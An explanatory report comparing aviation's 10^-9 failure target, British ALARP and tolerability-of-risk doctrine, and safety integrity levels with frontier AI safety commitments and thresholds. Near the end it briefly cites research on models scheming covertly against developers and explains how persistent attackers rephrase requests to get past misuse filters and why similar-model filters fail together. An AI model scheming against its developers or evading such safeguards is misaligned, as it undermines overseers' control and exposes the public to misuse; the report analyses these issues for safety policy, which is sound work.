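Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. A fire or a burst tyre can disable two hydraulic lines that run side by side, however reliable each one is. Engineers therefore have to search for common causes, including design and maintenance errors that affect both copies of a system. The rule against catastrophic single failures applies whatever their calculated probability, with narrow exceptions. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule published alongside the new circular, explains that the agency assumes single failures will happen.

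For software, aviation relies on control of the development process. Engineers write down what a system must do, check that the requirements are correct and complete, and verify that the finished system meets them. The worse the consequences of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be. The main standard for software is DO-178. The JAA guidance refers manufacturers to it because the guidance's own probability methods are "not directly applicable" to software, since nobody can estimate how many errors remain in a program. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, misreads how DO-178 relates to the target. It says DO-178 dictates a failure probability of 10^-9 per hour for functions such as flight control, and takes this as proof that verifiable numerical thresholds are possible for highly complex systems.

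Service records are the third kind of evidence. If a new system closely resembles one that has flown safely on many aeroplanes, a manufacturer may be able to rely partly on that history. Even a predicted rate below 10^-9 doesn't satisfy the FAA if experience has shown that the failure can happen. For a new kind of system without enough data, the manufacturer builds in extra caution and may relax it after collecting evidence in service.

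This approach has sometimes failed badly. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software responded to false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react quickly enough. Congress later told the FAA to emphasise clearer documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, which the agency did in its 2024 circular.

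### What AI developers have instead

AI developers can copy aviation's use of several safeguards. A company might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add a filter that checks its answers, and monitor accounts for suspicious behaviour. If each safeguard missed 1% of dangerous requests, and the misses were independent, only one dangerous request in a million would get past all three. But attackers look for requests that defeat every safeguard, and a filter built from a similar model may miss the same requests as the first model. Without evidence of independence, a developer has little basis for the one-in-a-million figure.

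AI developers have little that resembles aviation's design assurance. Engineers can check flight-control software against written requirements, but a language model learns most of its behaviour from data, and nobody can trace a particular ability or refusal to a requirement in the same way. Careful control of training may well make a model safer, but no accepted method uses evidence of that control to show that dangerous behaviour is extremely improbable.

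AI companies have a lot of usage data, but models change quickly, and one model's record may not apply to the next. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, says that frontier AI "simply has not generated data in the same way" as the products that established regulators oversee. It suggests collecting large amounts of data in a secure test environment to approximate years of experience at the FAA or the US drug regulator.

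Testing could help more with AI models than with aircraft, because a company can run many copies of a model at once and might complete billions of short tests. The tests would still have to resemble what real attackers will try, and many of the harms would happen outside the test environment, for example when someone combines a model's advice with laboratory skills and equipment.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the aviation figure more accurately than most, as a target for a safety argument "rather than a measured achievement". According to the paper, before researchers could calculate against a similar figure for AI, they would need data on how often failures happen, a system whose behaviour is stable over time, and a manageable list of ways it can fail. The list of failures is probably the hardest to obtain. British regulators could assume 100 failure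 conditions because they knew what an aeroplane's systems were for and roughly what would follow if each stopped working, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed set of functions.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that verification at 10^-9 is computationally intractable for any sufficiently complex AI system. But its result applies only to error tolerances below roughly 2^(-Ω(m)), where m is the system's complexity. This boundary shrinks exponentially as complexity grows, so for a complex enough system it would fall below 10^-9, and the result would no longer cover the aviation figure. Verification at that level would still face serious practical difficulties.

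The paper also contrasts the nine nines of reliability (99.9999999%) that it predicts society will demand of AI with the roughly six nines that commercial aviation achieves. Part of this gap exists because regulators never set the nine-nines target for a whole flight.

### The figure as an example of a regulator's limit

None of the four AI documents that quote the FAA limit as an example of risk acceptance proposes 10^-9 as a limit for AI. Campos and colleagues use the FAA limit to argue that regulators, rather than companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable, through democratically legitimate processes. Their example of a limit for AI is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Spread over the hours in a year, that is more than 10,000 times the aviation figure. AI Frontiers also presents the FAA as a model for future regulation,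 but accepts that standardised thresholds are hard to define for all AI risks today.

This is a good defence of the citation, and the history partly supports it. Aircraft manufacturers don't choose their own limits, and the FAA can refuse to certify a design. But the number began as a British engineering calculation, and the FAA adopted it in guidance that manufacturers don't have to follow. The agency put the definition of "extremely improbable" into its regulations in 2024, after public comment. Commenters included foreign regulators and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus, and almost all the organisations that commented wanted the American rule to match the European one more closely. Aviation is therefore a better example of a regulator and an industry agreeing on a technical standard than of a public deciding what risk to bear.

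The mistake about scope matters even if the figure is only an illustration. Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems. The closest aviation equivalent in the original calculation is 10^-7 per hour for all system failures, or 10^-6 for serious accidents from every cause. A regulator that took 10^-9 as the aggregate and followed aviation's method of dividing the aggregate among 100 routes to harm would set a limit of 10^-11 for each.

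Aviation's rule against single failures may be easier to adapt because it doesn't need a probability. A drafter could require that no single safeguard's failure allow a catastrophe, and evaluators could test this by switching the safeguards off one at a time. Ziosi and colleagues mention a version of the rule, "no single failure shall cause loss of life", and cite the FAA as an example. The FAA's rule is narrower, since it applies to catastrophic failures, which kill at least two people. Canada's aviation regulator asked the FAA to treat any death as catastrophic, but the agency declined, citing its long-standing practice and the need for consistency with Europe.

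## UK tolerability of risk, ALARP and the word "intolerable" in the Seoul commitments

British safety regulators set numerical limits on risk, but a company that meets them must still keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. This duty is usually called ALARP. British regulators have long called risks above the upper limit "intolerable". AI companies used the same word in the commitments they made in May 2024 at the Seoul summit, which the UK government hosted with South Korea. The word therefore plausibly came from British regulation, but the Seoul text leaves out most of what is distinctive about the British approach.

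### The legal duty

The ALARP test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The Coal Board had to keep the road secure unless this was not reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". An employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and can omit a precaution only if that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

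The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied this standard to employers in general. They must protect their workers, and anyone else their work might harm, "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer on trial has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

Inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, ask two questions set out in ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*: what more could the company do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do so? They ignore whether the company can afford a measure, so a small firm has to meet the same standard as a large one.

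Most ALARP decisions need no calculation. If an industry already has established precautions for a hazard, a company that adopts them has usually done enough. ONR calls these precautions "relevant good practice", and the law does not require them to be the best available. For new or unusual hazards, which would clearly include those from frontier AI, established practice is only a starting point, and the company has to argue its case in much more detail.

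### Three regions of risk

The numbers came almost 40 years after the *Edwards* case. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, though many experts at the time believed the subject was too difficult for most people. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) and revised it in 1992 after public comment and an inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point.

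HSE distinguished between accepting a risk and tolerating it. People who accept a risk are prepared to take it more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and want it reduced further where possible.

This distinction produces three regions. Intolerable risks are at the top, and no ordinary circumstances can justify them. An employer has to reduce them below the upper limit even if doing so would put it out of business. Tolerable risks are in the middle, where ALARP applies, and the closer a risk is to the upper limit, the more an employer has to spend relative to the benefit. Broadly acceptable risks are at the bottom, and regulators don't usually ask for further improvements there.

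The yearly limits are:

| Risk | Upper limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, any industry | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of a member of the public from a large industrial plant | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Death of any person from radiation after an accident at a nuclear site (ONR draft, 2026) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people, per site (ONR draft, 2026) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

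HSE based the workers' limit on the risks of existing jobs. A yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE then judged that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Basing a limit on risks people already accept is similar to Chauncey Starr's method for nuclear power, and it has the same weakness, because workers may accept a risk only because they can't find a better job.

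HSE's limit for accidents that kill many people, the 50-death criterion, is based on a more political decision about one place. In its 2001 policy statement, HSE traced the figure to a study of the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable.

The 2001 statement extended the framework from nuclear power to other hazards and explained why it combines several approaches. A fixed upper limit protects every individual equally, but applying it alone can mean spending huge sums on unlikely worst cases. Weighing costs against benefits avoids this, but it sets no ceiling on the risk that one person might bear. Requiring the latest technology everywhere would be absurd in some industries, and HSE gave the example of a furniture maker having to keep its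 factory as clean as a medicine factory. The framework therefore sets a fixed upper limit, mostly weighs costs against benefits below it, and uses technical standards throughout.

HSE says the individual limits "rarely bite" in practice. In construction, the death rate in 1999/2000 was 1 in 21,438, about 21 times lower than the workers' limit. For most employers, then, ALARP is the part of the framework that affects decisions. HSE can also act on risks below the lower limit. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, a risk in the broadly acceptable region, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks.

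### The limits for nuclear sites

The nuclear figures in the table come from ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)*, a draft issued for consultation in July 2026. The draft's upper limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people is 20 times stricter than HSE's general 50-death criterion. In 1992, HSE had also adopted a benchmark for new nuclear stations of 1 in 100,000 a year for the risk to any member of the public, which is ten times stricter than its general limit.

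ONR's numbers have no legal force. Inspectors use them to decide what to examine most closely and when to consider enforcement. An old plant above the upper limit may continue to run if its operator shows that nothing reasonably practicable would reduce the risk in the short term, and has a plan to reduce it as soon as possible. Otherwise, inspectors should consider shutting it down.

HSE also considered a limit for all of Britain's reactors together. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years across a whole programme of modern reactors would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had decided to apply a limit to each plant instead, partly because competing utilities would propose new stations one at a time and nobody knew how risky future designs would be. A limit on the total risk from AI would have the same problem.

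### An ALARP decision in numbers

Suppose a chemical plant stores toxic gas near 200 people. Engineers estimate that a serious leak will happen once in 10,000 years and kill 20 of them. All the figures in this example are invented. If everyone is equally exposed, each neighbour's yearly risk is

(1 ÷ 10,000) × (20 ÷ 200) = 1 in 100,000,

which is in the tolerable region, so ALARP applies.

The engineers propose an automatic shut-off valve for £300,000. It would prevent nine out of ten leaks over the plant's remaining 30 years. The expected number of deaths it would avoid is

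20 × 0.0001 × 0.9 × 30 = 0.054.

If the company values each avoided death at £2 million, the valve is worth £108,000. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, because it costs nearly three times as much as it is worth. Under ALARP the company can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate, and the answer depends on what "grossly" means:

| Cost may exceed benefit by a factor of | Most the company has to spend | Must it buy the valve? |
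|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cost-benefit analysis) | £108,000 | No |
| 2 | £216,000 | No |
| 5 | £540,000 | Yes |
| 10 | £1,080,000 | Yes |

British law doesn't set the factor, but a company should expect it to be high near the upper limit and low near the lower limit.

If the company buys the valve, each neighbour's risk falls to one in a million, the edge of the broadly acceptable region. Moving the gas to a remote site for £12 million would remove the remaining risk, avoiding another 0.006 expected deaths, worth £12,000. The cost is 1,000 times the benefit, so the company can justify not moving it.

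The calculation is only as reliable as the estimate of one leak in 10,000 years. If leaks were ten times as frequent, the valve would be worth £1.08 million and even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour it. But ONR treats the ALARP test as mainly qualitative, so a company can answer the two questions, what more it could do and why it shouldn't do it, without a calculation.

### What the companies promised at Seoul

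The Seoul signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". According to the UK government's announcement, they also promised that in the most extreme circumstances they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risks below the thresholds.

The word "threshold" has slightly different meanings in these two promises. Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to give usable instructions for a biological weapon, and its new model has that ability. The company adds a filter that blocks dangerous answers. Under the first promise, this mitigation may make the risk tolerable. The second promise requires the company to keep risks below the threshold, but the filter hasn't changed what the model can do. That promise makes sense only if the threshold is a level of risk that remains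 after safeguards, and the commitments do refer elsewhere to residual risk. HSE's limits don't have this ambiguity because they always apply to the risk that remains after precautions.

The Seoul text contains an upper limit that is, on paper, stricter than the British one. HSE allows an activity in the top region to continue for exceptional reasons, and ONR may let an old plant run above its limit for a time. The companies' promise has no such exception. But this strictness means little if a company can set the limit wherever it likes, and the Seoul text contains no numbers.

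The commitments also don't include a lower limit. HSE needs one because ALARP would otherwise oblige employers to consider smaller and smaller improvements indefinitely. The Seoul signatories have no similar duty, so they don't need a lower limit. They promised to find additional safeguards as needed to keep risks below the thresholds, and to keep investing in their ability to assess and reduce risk. These promises are the nearest equivalent to ALARP in the text, but they don't oblige a company whose model is just below its threshold to make it any safer.

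The lack of an ALARP duty is probably the biggest practical difference between the Seoul commitments and the UK framework. If a developer found that its model was just short of a dangerous ability and that monitoring suspicious accounts would cost very little, ALARP would require the monitoring. Under the Seoul commitments, the developer could release the model without it. Few British workplaces come close to the upper limit on risk, so a framework that copied the limit but omitted ALARP would leave out the duty that British employers deal with most often.

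Britain also requires independent judgement of the risks. A nuclear operator needs a licence, has to satisfy ONR's inspectors that its safety case is adequate, and can be taken to court. HSE wrote in 1992 that Parliament and the public, rather than regulators, should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. In the Seoul commitments, the phrase "would be deemed intolerable" leaves open who decides. The law firm Freshfields took it to be the company, summarising the promise as covering risks that "would be deemed by it to be 'intolerable'". The companies agreed to take input on their thresholds from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but no government has to approve the thresholds.

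### Where "intolerable" may have come from

The Seoul commitments cite no source for the word "intolerable" and do not mention HSE or ALARP. The word resembles the language of British safety doctrine, but on this evidence there is no documented link. An account from one of the drafters could change this.

The best argument for a British origin is that the UK government helped organise the summit and published the commitments. British officials still use "intolerable" for the top region of HSE's framework, including in a government paper on nuclear regulation from March 2026. This evidence shows only that they could have borrowed the word. HSE itself mostly switched to "unacceptable" for the top region in 2001, although it kept "intolerable" for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

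The rest of the promise has a much closer precedent in AI policy. In October 2023, shortly before the first AI summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which describes a practice called responsible capability scaling. A company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards for each one, and prepares to pause if it reaches a threshold without them. The Seoul promise has the same structure, so the drafters didn't need HSE for that, though HSE's documents might be the source of the word "intolerable".

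International standards are another possible source for the word "intolerable". ISO/IEC Guide 51, the guidance for people who write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Engineers in many countries would know the term from there without having read anything by HSE. This route may itself be partly British, because IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, has an annex on ALARP and tolerable risk. A drafter could therefore have picked up HSE's vocabulary second-hand, and the wording of the commitments would be the same either way.

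"Intolerable" is also an ordinary English word, and governments at the same summit seem not to have treated it as a technical term. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists a separate statement that ministers agreed on 22 May, the day after the companies' announcement, in which they referred to thresholds at which risks would be "severe" without appropriate mitigations. If the British hosts had wanted to bring HSE's doctrine into AI policy, the ministers' statement would have been a natural place to do so.

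The missing parts are also evidence against direct borrowing. ALARP is the best-known feature of British safety law, and drafters working from HSE's documents would have seen it on almost every page. But they may have left it out deliberately, since companies from several countries had to agree to the text and might have objected to a continuing duty to reduce risk.

### The word after Seoul

The companies were supposed to publish their thresholds before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Koessler and colleagues say the published frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic include thresholds at which risks would be "unacceptable". HSE treats unacceptable and intolerable risks as much the same, but a risk can be tolerable without being acceptable. If AI companies use "tolerable" and "acceptable" interchangeably, they lose the category of risks that people put up with only while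 someone is working to reduce them.

Most developers still use capability thresholds, which fit the first Seoul promise better than the second. Someone has to judge separately whether the safeguards are adequate, and in the British system an inspector would review that judgement.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed a definition of intolerable AI risk, and the EU code requires its signatories to set criteria for accepting systemic risks, but neither changes what the Seoul signatories promised.

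### Is ALARP too vague?

Critics of ALARP in the nuclear industry say that nobody knows exactly what "reasonably practicable" requires, and that companies and inspectors respond to the uncertainty by being too cautious. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the government set up under the economist John Fingleton, reported in its interim findings that disagreements over the phrase had encouraged risk aversion and a reluctance to challenge decisions, which added time and expense.

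The courts have added to the uncertainty. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) cites a 2011 judgment of the UK's highest court that described the gross disproportion test as "an unjustified gloss" on the law. ONR's guidance still relies on *Edwards* and gross disproportion, while the taskforce wanted a test of simple proportionality. Under that test, the company in the chemical plant example would not have to buy the valve, because it would have to spend only as much as the benefit was worth.

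The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) accepted much of the criticism. It said that the nuclear sector's interpretation of HSE's framework had become excessively cautious without meaningfully improving safety. Its main example was ONR's target of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) a year for a member of the public near a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, 130 times as much. The government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and appoint an expert panel to define the terms for the three regions.

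The dose target is better evidence of a problem with the lower limit than with ALARP itself. The figures HSE used for radiation workers in 1992 imply that 1 mSv a year adds a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 20,000. On that basis, 0.02 mSv corresponds to one in a million, the edge of the broadly acceptable region. So the figure followed from HSE's framework, and the problem arose if inspectors and companies treated it as a target to reach at any cost.

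ONR (2026) proposes to fix this partly by renaming the lower limits from "basic safety objectives" to "regulatory focus levels". Inspectors would not ask for improvements below them. ONR would also raise the public dose figure from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv. By HSE's 1992 conversion, that is a yearly risk of about 1 in 200,000, five times the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. ONR's draft still gives one in a million as the boundary of that region, so the new dose figure no longer matches it. ONR says that it took account of doses around existing sites and how accurately they can be measured, which are reasonable considerations.

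Defenders of ALARP can reply that its vagueness helps innovators. ONR lets a company depart from established practice if it can show it has met the legal duty in another way. A rule that specified the exact equipment would be clearer, but could block a better design that nobody had thought of when the regulator wrote it. The government partly agrees. It calls HSE's framework a well-respected tool whose broad terms "provide flexibility and accommodate innovation", and it does not plan to revise the framework itself. HSE is rewriting its guidance for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles.

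Other critics think the reforms go too far. Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the government bases its case on assumption and plays down safety risks. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), by lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, raises a separate concern that the reforms could make regulators less independent. The government wants ONR to consider economic growth, national security and the climate in its decisions, which would give the regulator more reasons to tolerate a risk.

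The complaint about vagueness is probably more serious for AI than for nuclear power. A nuclear operator can usually find out what other operators do and what ONR has accepted before. An AI developer has few settled practices to rely on, so "reasonably practicable" would initially mean whatever the developer and its regulator agreed on. But requiring developers to explain why they have not adopted a cheap and obvious safeguard would be useful even without agreed numbers, and it would not stop them from trying new approaches.

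The British definitions are unsettled. The expert panel was due to report by June 2026. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that some promised clarifications, including definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. ONR plans to publish its revised principles by the end of 2026 and to update its risk framework once it has the panel's findings.

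## Safety integrity levels and graded AI assurance

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades for how reliably a protective system must work. Engineers in process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, use SILs to turn a limit on accident risk, such as the British tolerability limits, into a specification for a particular shutdown system. Some researchers have applied SILs to AI, and others have compared them with the tiers in AI companies' safety frameworks. The comparison is inexact because a SIL grades a safeguard, while an AI tier is usually based first on how dangerous a model is.

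### Hazards and safety functions

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when something goes wrong. Its main international standard is IEC 61508, which IEC 61511 adapts for the process industries.

Engineers start with a hazard, such as a large tank of petrol, and an event that could cause harm, such as an overfill. They then specify a safety function that brings the plant to a safe state. For the tank, a sensor detects when the level is too high, a controller reads the signal, and a valve stops the flow. The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to this whole chain. Manufacturers quote SILs for individual components, but the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects a company to confirm that the complete function is reliable enough.

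A function needed no more than about once a year works in "low demand" mode, and engineers measure how likely it is to fail when called on. For a function in frequent or constant use, they measure dangerous failures per hour. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by an industry group, gives the low-demand bands. The railway paper *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the hourly bands for the top three levels.

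| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The railway paper equates SIL 4 with one failure in 100,000 years. This is true only at the strict end of the SIL 4 band, which matches the aviation target. The lenient end allows a failure about every 11,400 years.

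### Deriving the level for a petrol tank

Process engineers commonly use layer of protection analysis to find the required safety integrity level. They estimate how often an event that could start an accident will occur, multiply by the chance that each existing safeguard fails, and compare the result with a tolerable accident frequency. The new safety function must bring the estimated frequency down to the tolerable one.

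Suppose the tank's ordinary level control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year. This is a realistic figure, since HSE doesn't let companies claim fewer than 10^-5 failures per hour, or about 0.09 a year, for a control system that they haven't designed as a safety system. An operator who hears an alarm can also stop the flow. HSE's typical figure for an operator failing to act correctly is 1 in 10, or 1 in 100 with exceptional care over training and alarm design. If the operator is the only other safeguard, the safety function will have to act

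0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times a year.

If the tolerable frequency of an overfill is 2 in 100,000 years, the function may fail on at most

(2 × 10^-5) ÷ 0.01 = 2 × 10^-3

of those occasions. That is 2 in 1,000 demands, which is in the SIL 2 band. If the company couldn't count on the operator at all, the limit would be 2 in 10,000 and the function would need SIL 3.

As in aviation, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and HSL (2016), a report from HSE's laboratory, lists independence among the rules of the method. If the alarm and the automatic valve both relied on one level sensor that was stuck 1% of the time, both would fail whenever it was stuck. The tank would then overfill at least 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, 50 times the tolerable frequency.

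An overfilled petrol tank caused the 2005 explosion at Buncefield in England. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* later examined how operators of similar sites did their LOPA calculations. Companies can also choose a safety integrity level without exact probabilities, by grading how likely the accident is, how bad it would be and whether people could escape.

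### Hardware failures that engineers can count

Valves and sensors wear out at rates that engineers can estimate from experience. In an example from the 61508 Association, a valve assembly develops a hidden dangerous fault 2.1 times per million hours, and technicians test it once a year. A fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so the chance that the valve has failed when needed is about

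(2.1 × 10^-6 × 8,760 hours) ÷ 2 = 0.009,

or 1 in 109. The design has two valves, either of which can stop the flow. If they failed independently, both would be out of action about once in 9,000 demands. The Association assumes that 10% of failures affect both valves, and this raises the figure to about 1 in 950.

With its sensors and controllers included, the system fails once in 777 demands. The Association then allows for more shared failures among the sensors and for yearly tests that miss some faults, including 15% of those in the valves. With these allowances, the system fails once in 295 demands.

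Both results are in the SIL 2 band, but the petrol tank needs a function that fails no more than once in 500 demands. A system that fails once in 295 demands would qualify as SIL 2 but miss that target. Anyone who uses the four levels for AI without the calculation behind them could make the same mistake.

### Design faults, software and trained models

Programming errors don't come from wear, so engineers can't count them the way they count hardware failures. They call the failures these errors cause "systematic". Like aviation's software standard, IEC 61508 requires stricter development methods at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). Developers may have to trace each requirement through the design or add a monitor that works differently from the main program. Software can therefore be called "SIL 3" because its developers used methods considered good enough for that level, even if nobody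 has measured how often it fails.

Trained models fit this approach badly. The main international guidance is the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that trained models lack written requirements to trace. It also describes a problem with checking each safety measure separately, as engineers normally do. Adding training examples to reduce one risk may also change how the model handles another.

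TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards cover part of the work, and developers can identify extra methods for the rest.
- Class III: no known methods reduce the risk enough.

The code libraries used to run a neural network can be in Class I, but the network itself is more likely to be in Class II or III. A general-purpose language model would probably be in Class III for most safety functions, because nobody can yet show that it behaves predictably across all its uses.

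Developers can avoid much of the problem by keeping AI out of the safety function. An AI system might adjust a chemical process for efficiency while a conventional system, which the AI can't affect, shuts the plant down in an emergency. The existing standards then apply regardless of the AI's class. Engineers can also restrict an AI controller to valve settings they have already shown to be safe. This would be much harder with a chatbot, since no simple range separates safe text from dangerous text.

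When nobody can prove that an AI component works, TR 5469 allows developers to derive an acceptable failure rate from the goal for the whole system and use that rate to choose the number of tests. To be 95% confident that a function fails on no more than 2 in 1,000 demands, testers need about 1,500 independent tests without a failure. Running that many tests is practical, unlike the billions of hours needed for the aviation target, but the result holds only if the tests resemble real use.

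The existing rules on AI are also narrower than some authors suggest. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reports that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, partly because AI makes software harder to understand, predict and test. The table entry the paper cites is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which suggests the advice concerns AI used to correct faults rather than AI in general. According to TR 5469, the standards bodies are reviewing that entry for future editions.

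A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to BSI, the British standards body, it is needed because companies are starting to use AI in safety-critical systems such as autonomous vehicles, and the general functional safety standards don't fully cover AI. The new specification has three parts. Part 1 will contain requirements for use alongside the existing standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project record. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 has examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

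This work should help a manufacturer that wants to put a trained model in a machine's safety system, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a company may release a general-purpose model.

### Who has proposed integrity levels for AI

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concludes that an AI needs a SIL if it performs a safety-related task. Engineers would treat the AI as a black box and set the level by the usual methods, because the level depends on what happens if the system misbehaves, not on how it works inside. The same view appears in TR 5469. This is sensible, but it settles only how reliable the AI has to be, and showing that the AI meets that requirement is harder.

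*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) uses integrity levels to argue for testing models on inputs unlike their training data. It also compares grades across industries, putting the top automotive grade at about 10^-8 failures per hour and the top aviation grade at 10^-9, so "the highest level" can mean a different failure rate in each industry.

Railway engineers have used SILs to decide where not to use AI. On the Copenhagen Metro, speed control is a SIL 4 function and door management is SIL 3. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* says railways do not currently use AI for tasks such as detecting obstacles on the track, where lives depend on the result and the required SIL is high.

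The proposal closest to frontier AI comes from *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York. They call Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels a "potential analogue" of SILs, and suggest developing industry standards for the separate hazards or components that these tiers cover, much as car makers have their own integrity levels. They also acknowledge that safety engineers have long had reservations about SILs. Khlaaf and Myers West use a table of SILs to illustrate the quantified targets they find missing from frontier frameworks.

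These citations come from researchers and don't show that AI companies took their tiers from functional safety. Anthropic named a different precedent, the biosafety levels used in laboratories.

### How an AI tier differs from a SIL

The engineer in the petrol tank example started with a tolerable frequency of accidents and calculated how reliable one safeguard had to be. A developer that uses capability thresholds starts with a model's ability instead, and this procedure does not determine how often the safeguards may fail.

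Identical tanks at different sites can need automatic shut-offs with different safety integrity levels. The shut-off doesn't need to be as reliable if the site has an extra independent barrier or fewer people nearby. An AI tier based only on a model's capability stays the same whether a company offers the model to 100 vetted researchers or 100 million members of the public.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes using capability scores only as inputs to a risk model. In the petrol example, a capability score is most like the size of the tank, which helps an engineer estimate how bad an accident could be but not how often one will happen.

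Some AI research produces figures that resemble risk reduction factors. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut the rate of scheming, meaning covert behaviour against a developer's wishes, from over 10% to under 1%. SIL 1 begins at roughly a tenfold reduction. But these rates measure how often models schemed in tests. An engineer would also need to know how often models would scheme in real use, and how often that would lead to harm.

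### Obstacles to a SIL for a whole model

A general-purpose model has no single safety function. For a tank that could overfill, the safety function is to stop the inflow, but a model might contribute to a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a user's bad medical decision, and each would need different protection. The safe state is also unclear. A company can block an answer or suspend an account, but only for copies of the model that it runs itself.

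Attackers also change what a failure probability means because, unlike a petrol tank, they can deliberately keep trying to get past a safeguard. If a filter misses 1 in 500 dangerous requests at random, someone who rewrites a request 500 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one version through. A skilled attacker would do better by learning from each refusal. The filter would have a SIL 2 failure rate per request but still be weak protection against a persistent person.

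A second filter may help less than expected, because the two are unlikely to fail independently. If each misses 1 in 100 requests and 10% of the misses are shared, as the 61508 Association assumed for its valves, about 1 request in 900 gets past both, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the failures were independent. For AI filters, the shared fraction could be much higher. TR 5469 notes that inputs designed to fool one model often fool models with other architectures, and that combining several models does not always give enough protection.

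These objections are strong against assigning a SIL to an entire frontier model but weaker against applying the method to a single safeguard with a narrow function.

### A misuse classifier as a safety function

A misuse classifier is a model that checks requests or answers and blocks dangerous ones. It has one task and a clear safe state, which is to withhold the answer. A developer can test it separately from the main model.

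Suppose that two groups a year make a serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon, and identity checks stop nine attempts in ten before the group gains access. The developer, or preferably a regulator, decides that one successful attempt in 1,000 years is tolerable. All these numbers are invented. The classifier may then fail on

0.001 ÷ (2 × 0.1) = 0.005

of the attempts it faces, or 1 in 200, which is in the SIL 2 band.

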